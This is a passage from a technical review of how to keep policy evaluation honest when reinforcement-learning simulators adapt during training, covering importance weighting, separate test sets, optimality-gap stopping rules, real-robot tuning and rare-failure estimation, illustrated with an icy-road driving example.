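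Letting the simulator learn alongside the policy can even reduce the problem. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model on 1,500 episodes, improves the policy inside it, then updates the model with 1,000 episodes from the improved policy. The update gives the model data on the situations that the new policy creates. Success on a set of simulated manipulation tasks rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method that used the same number of episodes to train a fixed model reached 50.9%. WoVR also changed the model's design and started some episodes near critical moments, so the update accounts for only part of the gain. Its world model is trained to predict outcomes, an objective that does not reward making the policy look successful.

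Some world models already rank policies well. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates across a range of robot policies. But correlation doesn't reveal a constant error, so a model that overestimated every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points would still have a correlation of 1.

### What OFFER's weights rule out

None of this shows that OFFER makes its agents look better than they are, and there are good reasons to think it doesn't. If p is correct and the program keeps the weights, no permitted ψ can change the average score. The simulator step minimises the weighted variance rather than trying to raise the score, and this keeps important events in the simulator. Each update uses a new episode, so the policy has no fixed set of samples to overfit. Ciosek and Whiteson also scored their policies in the original environment.

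This argument concerns the average score, and a single test can still mislead. Suppose the true ice rate is 3% and the simulated rate is 0.1%. A test of 50 weighted episodes has a 95% chance of containing no ice, in which case fast driving scores 9.71. In the remaining tests, each icy episode counts as −15,000, which brings the average over all tests down to −5.3. Minimising the variance moves ψ away from such settings, but an engineer who ran one test before then would probably see a misleadingly high score.

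The weights also need the right p. If the engineer enters an ice rate of 0.1% instead of 3%, the weighted score for fast driving converges to 9.49 whatever ψ is, the same wrong score that the drifting simulator gave. An engineer who estimated p from 50 recorded drives would have a 22% chance of seeing no ice.

The weights also cannot make up for conditions the simulator never produces. With no simulated ice, every episode of fast driving has a weighted score of 0.97 × 10 = 9.7. World models trained on few failures have a similar gap, which is harder to notice because nobody has listed the conditions they can produce.

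Finally, someone may test the policy under q and forget the weights. The policy then looks worse than it is if the rare event is harmful, and better if it is beneficial. If OFFER has raised the ice rate to 61%, fast driving scores −301, which is far too low. In the half cheetah task, the rare event brought a large bonus, and FPO made it about thirty times as common. If Paul and colleagues had not scored their policies under p, they would have counted the bonus about thirty times too often.

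There appears to be no documented case in which an adaptive proposal like OFFER's inflated the score of an agent that someone then deployed. The documented overestimates come from learned world models and from ordinary simulators with inaccurate physics. The nearest case among adaptive methods is the racing curriculum in which the agent trained on too little ice, but Jiang, Dennis and colleagues revealed the harm to its performance by testing it on tracks with the true amount.

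## How can the test stay honest when the training simulator adapts?

The training simulator can change as much as training requires, as long as the changes don't affect the test. The test needs its own settings, either drawn from p or weighted to correct for the difference from p. It is harder to keep test results from gradually becoming training data.

### Training in one environment and scoring in another

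Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) formalize this separation in *Position*. They use the term "environment shaping" for all the changes an engineer makes to a simulated task so that a policy can learn it, including extra rewards for partial progress, simpler actions, easier starting positions and altered physics. By this definition, choosing OFFER's ψ would be one kind of shaping.

Their scheme begins with sample environments from the conditions the robot will face. For a robot that unloads dishwashers, one sample is a dishwasher with a particular load. Some samples, with the original task and reward, form the test environment. The engineer modifies the others to make the shaped environment, where the policy trains. If f stands for the modification, the scheme has two levels:

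θ*(f) = the θ that maximises J_shaped(θ)
f* = the f that maximises J_test(θ*(f))

The policy therefore learns from the shaped environment, but only its test score determines which shaping is kept. In the driving example with 3% ice, shaping that removes the ice produces a fast driver who averages −5.3 in the test. The scheme instead keeps enough ice to produce a slow driver, because that driver scores 2.

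Park and colleagues also measured how much shaping matters. They took three standard robot tasks, removed one piece of shaping at a time, retrained the policy, and scored it in a fully unshaped environment. A simulated humanoid scored 7,554 with all the shaping and 67 when the policy had to command raw motor torques. For a robot hand, however, replacing the usual variety of goals with a single goal during training raised the score from 38,777 to 141,155. Comparing scores from inside the shaped environments would have been unreliable, because the task differs from one version to the next.

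### How repeated use wears out a test

Park and colleagues note that an engineer can reserve the test environment for evaluation only. In their formal loop, though, the engineer sees the test score after every round and uses it to revise f. Over many rounds, f can overfit to the particular samples in the test instead of suiting the conditions they represent.

Suppose the driving test has 50 fixed roads and, by chance, none of them has ice. Removing ice from training then raises the test score from 2 to 10, so the loop moves towards an ice-free simulator, just as a program that maximises simulated return would. Further rounds on the same roads cannot reveal the mistake.

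The best of many test scores tends to be too high even when the test is a fair sample. Suppose an engineer tries many kinds of shaping that all produce equally good policies, and each test score has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of 10 scores is then too high by 1.5 points, the best of 100 by 2.5, and the best of 6,000 by 3.7. Drawing new roads for every round would remove the quirks of the original 50, but the winning score would still be too high because the engineer picked it for being high. An unbiased score requires one more set of roads, which nobody uses until all the choices are final.

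### Separate levels for tuning

GERS, a method from Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the tuning levels apart from the test. It adjusts the reward and leaves the training physics alone. The policy trains in a single simulator on

r(s, a) + ν · φ(s, a)

where r is the original reward, φ lists the state and action variables, and ν gives each of them a weight. An evolutionary search proposes 60 versions of ν and trains a policy with each for 81,920 steps. It then scores the policies, using the original reward, on 25 validation simulators with different physics. The best policy becomes the starting point for the next generation, for up to 100 generations. The final test uses 100 other simulators.

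The table shows the average test return over five runs. Domain randomisation trained directly on the validation simulators as well as the original one.

| Task | Training in one simulator | Domain randomisation | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| Half cheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

GERS did better than training in a single simulator on every task. It also clearly beat domain randomisation on the hopper, but on the other tasks their results were close, given how much individual runs varied.

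The search may score up to 6,000 policies on the same 25 simulators, so the winner's validation score is probably too high. GERS limits this bias by changing the starting positions in each generation and by never carrying forward an old record score. The test scores don't have this bias because the search never used the test simulators.

Even an unbiased score doesn't show why a policy improved. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of many policies could have produced some of the gain without a better reward. They suggest repeating the search with the reward left unchanged. GERS also used far more simulation, with about 490 million steps for a full search compared with 50 million for domain randomisation.

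### Stopping when fresh policies cannot do much better

A test score shows how good a policy is, but not how much better another policy could have been. SPOTA, the method that Muratore and colleagues built around simulation optimisation bias, estimates this optimality gap and keeps training until the estimate is small. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a set of simulators from p and train a candidate policy on them.
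2. Draw 20 fresh sets and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate on each reference policy's simulators, with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and record how far the reference policy is ahead.
4. Calculate an upper limit for the average lead, with about 95% confidence. Stop if it is below a chosen threshold, and otherwise start again with more simulators.

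The comparison favours the reference policies, because each one is compared with the candidate on the same simulators it trained on. If training finds the best policy for each set of simulators, the reference policies' average lead is at least as large as the true gap. In the driving example, with 3% ice and 50 roads per reference policy, a fast driver would trail by 9.0 on average, compared with a true gap of 7.3, and a slow driver would trail by 1.7, compared with a true gap of 0. With enough reference policies, a threshold of 5 would reject the fast driver and accept the slow one.

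The rule can fail if training gets stuck. When the reference policies are as poor as the candidate, the measured gap is small and SPOTA stops too early. The rule also takes a lot of computation, since each round needs 21 training runs, and in the published settings the candidate trains on only a fifth of the sampled simulators.

When the simulator adapts, the fresh sets must come from p, not q. If they came from a simulator with 80% ice, SPOTA would measure no gap for the slow driver and accept it, even if the true rate of ice were 1% and fast driving were better.

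Muratore and colleagues set SPOTA's thresholds at 50 points of return for the ball-balancing plate and 60 for the pole on a cart, and the final upper limits were 46.42 and 55.14. SPOTA's policies mostly worked on the real machines. So did those from EPOpt, which also varies the simulator but has no such stopping rule. The robot results are therefore better evidence for varying the simulator than for the stopping rule.

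All the policies lost more performance when moved to the real cart than when moved to the real plate. Muratore and colleagues suspect a worn plastic gear that the simulator did not model. SPOTA's limit does not cover unmodeled effects, because it applies only if the real machine is one of the possibilities in p.

### Scoring on the real machine

BayRn avoids that assumption by choosing ψ according to returns on the real robot. For the swinging pendulum, ψ contained eight numbers, the means and variances of two masses and two lengths. BayRn began with five random choices of ψ, trained a policy for each, and ran each policy five times on the robot. It could then try up to 15 more choices of ψ in the same way, so the search took at most 100 real trials.

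To compare BayRn with other methods, Muratore and colleagues trained 20 policies per method and ran each five times, totaling 700 real trials over the two tasks. On the pendulum, the median policy solved the task both with BayRn and with a fixed, randomly chosen ψ, but results varied much more with the fixed ψ. Policies trained without any variation in the simulator failed completely. BayRn also did better than a fixed ψ at swinging the ball into the cup.

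On the pendulum, BayRn's final average masses and lengths were within 10% of the standard values, although the search doesn't optimize for realism. BayRn can't distinguish a bad ψ from a training run that failed for other reasons, since both give a low score.

SimOpt, one of the comparison methods, adjusts ψ until simulated movements match recorded ones. It usually solved the pendulum task, but sometimes settled on extreme values of ψ. The next policy was then useless and produced poor recordings, which made the next ψ worse too. So adapting a simulator to real data doesn't guarantee accuracy when the policy determines which data are collected.

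### A test can make ice common too

Real trials measure rare dangers poorly because most trials contain no danger. A simulated test can produce the danger more often and use importance weights to keep the average correct. If the true ice rate is 3%, a test with 50% ice multiplies each icy result by 0.03/0.5 = 0.06 and each clear one by 0.97/0.5 = 1.94. The table shows the effect on the score for fast driving.

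| Test | Icy road counts as | Clear road counts as | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% ice | −500 | 10 | −5.3 | 87 |
| 50% ice, with weights | −30 | 19.4 | −5.3 | 24.7 |
| 50% ice, without weights | −500 | 10 | −245 | 255 |

An engineer would need about 7,570 episodes at 3% ice to measure the average with a standard error of 1, but only 610 in the weighted test. The weighted test also cuts the chance of seeing no ice in 50 episodes from 22% to practically zero.

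The same test is worse for the slow driver, who earns 2 on every road. Weighting turns that 2 into 0.12 on an icy road and 3.88 on a clear one, which adds noise to a score that had none. To find out which driver is better, the engineer can run both on the same roads and weight the difference between their scores. The weighted difference has a standard deviation of 22.8 when 50% of the test roads are icy, compared with 87 when 3% are.

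OFFER's final q is a reasonable starting point for such a test, but it may not be the best one, because OFFER chooses q to reduce the variance of the gradient, not of the score. The test also needs new episodes, because the policy has already learned from the old ones.

### Estimating how often a system fails

Engineers used weighted tests for rare failures before the current work on adaptive training. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested a controller that balances a pendulum for 20 time steps against random pushes. It failed in about 2 of every 100,000 episodes. They knew the true distribution of the pushes, and their program learned another distribution, q, that used the pendulum's motion to make harmful pushes more common.

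As with OFFER, the program learns nothing until the rare event occurs. Corso and colleagues therefore start by counting the worst episodes in each batch as failures, even if the pendulum stayed up. As q improves, they tighten the definition of failure until only real failures count.

In the version with five possible pushes, 50,000 ordinary episodes would contain 1.3 failures on average, with a 28% chance of containing none. Over ten repetitions, estimates from ordinary sampling differed from the reference failure rate by an average of 99%. Estimates from the best weighted method, which combined four proposals, differed by 11%. The reference rate was estimated from 5 million ordinary episodes, which contained about 127 failures, so its standard error is about 9%. Some of the 11% may therefore come from error in the reference rate.

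When the pushes could have any strength, a single proposal tended to find only one of the two directions in which the pendulum could fall. With the method that did best overall, its estimates were 51% too low on average, but their standard deviation between repetitions was only 2 percentage points, so repeating the test would not have revealed that half the failures were missing. With two proposals, each could specialise in one direction, and the average error shrank to −4%. In early trials, the method failed when it had to control many kinds of disturbance at once.

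Some tests only search for failures and don't estimate how often they happen. Corso and colleagues describe an earlier test of a self-driving car in which a program controlled a pedestrian's movements and the car's sensor noise, and was rewarded for causing a collision. This can expose a weakness, but the share of simulated drives that end in a collision doesn't measure the risk on real roads. Converting that share into a real crash rate would require weights, which depend on a reliable p for how pedestrians behave. In that test, the probabilities came from expert knowledge.

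### When the world differs from the simulator

A sampling method that is efficient in the simulator can be inefficient in the world. *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for tests that change the agent's actions instead of the weather. The program learns in a simulator which actions would give the least noisy score, then uses them to collect real data. Because the weights depend only on action probabilities, the average score stays correct when the physics changes, though its variance can rise.

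The method prepares for this by training against an opponent that alters the transition probabilities to make the variance as large as possible. The tests used an inventory problem and small random decision problems with up to 30 states, with 900 runs for each result. Each method was tested under the changes that were worst for it. Variance increased more with two earlier variance-reduction methods than with ordinary sampling, and it increased least with the new method.

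The new method also had less variance than ordinary sampling when all the methods faced the same changes. That comparison favored the new method, because Chen and colleagues had chosen the changes that were worst for ordinary sampling. Their convergence guarantee weakens quickly as episodes get longer. If the weight for a single action can reach 2, the error bound contains a factor of more than a million after ten steps.

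A test that changes the weather is riskier because its weights contain p. If the true ice rate changes, the average itself is wrong.

### Is the simulator the goal or a stand-in?

A score can also mislead when readers misunderstand the simulator's purpose. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should distinguish between solving a simulator and using it as a proxy for learning in deployment. Someone who wants to solve a simulator may run many copies, reset the agent to useful states and keep the best policy found. An agent learning in deployment has one environment, no such resets, and rewards that count from the start, so an experiment meant to represent deployment should have the same constraints.

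Their main example is PQN, a fast learning algorithm, on the simple video game Asterix. They compared 128 parallel copies of the game with a single copy, using 30 runs of 5 million steps. Learning was much slower with one copy, and performance was worse until they made the algorithm collect 4,096 steps before each update, the same amount as in the parallel version.

The comparison counts one step in all 128 copies as a single step, so the parallel version had 128 times as much experience at every point. Its advantage is therefore unsurprising, but a reader who saw only the fast learning curve might expect similar speed from an agent that has just one world to learn in.

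In another experiment, agents trained with PPO for 50 million steps. Their performance eventually collapsed, while the best policy saved during training kept its high score. This is a good result for someone who only needs a policy for the simulator, but a failure for an agent that must keep learning in deployment.

Changing ψ is another advantage that exists only in a simulator. OFFER's learning curve shows how quickly a policy improves when the simulator can produce tornadoes on demand, so it isn't evidence of how quickly an agent would learn in the real world. Robots that train in an adapted simulator and are then deployed fit neither of the two categories, and Vandergrift and colleagues treat them separately. Adapting the simulator is legitimate in that case, and the result that matters is how the finished policy performs under the true conditions.

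They also answer several objections:

- Some researchers may think the purpose is always clear from the context. Vandergrift and colleagues point to Dreamer, an agent that plays Minecraft. It learned its own model of the game, which suggests practice for the real world, but it trained on 64 copies at once.
- Others may see solving simulators as just the first stage of training robots. The reply is that people also solve simulators for their own sake, for example to find molecules or faster ways to multiply matrices.
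- Restrictions slow research down, and someone could deal with the differences later. Vandergrift and colleagues answer that later researchers would still need to know which results depended on the simulator.
- It may seem obvious that agents do worse in deployment. Better algorithms may overcome many of the difficulties there, but no algorithm can make copies of the world.
- Purists may reject any method that exploits a simulator. Such methods have produced strong players of Go and poker, so Vandergrift and colleagues see no reason to give them up.

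The objection about speed is the strongest, and they concede that experiments with a single copy can be painfully slow. But their basic request is only for a sentence stating the simulator's purpose. For an adapted simulator, readers also need to know how the training and test conditions relate to the real ones.

### What to publish with the score

Four pieces of information would let a reader check a score from an adaptive simulator:

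- The true distribution p, and where it came from. If the 3% ice rate comes from 1,000 recorded drives, its standard error is about 0.54 percentage points. This alone gives the fast driver's score a standard error of about 2.8, which no number of simulated episodes can reduce.
- The final q in training, and the q used in the test. A reader can then check whether the test covered the important conditions. It also helps to state how many test episodes contained the rare event.
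- Whether training and testing used importance weights.
- Who could change the test, and how often anyone saw its results before the final score. A program that chooses ψ by the test score counts too, even if no person ever looked at it.
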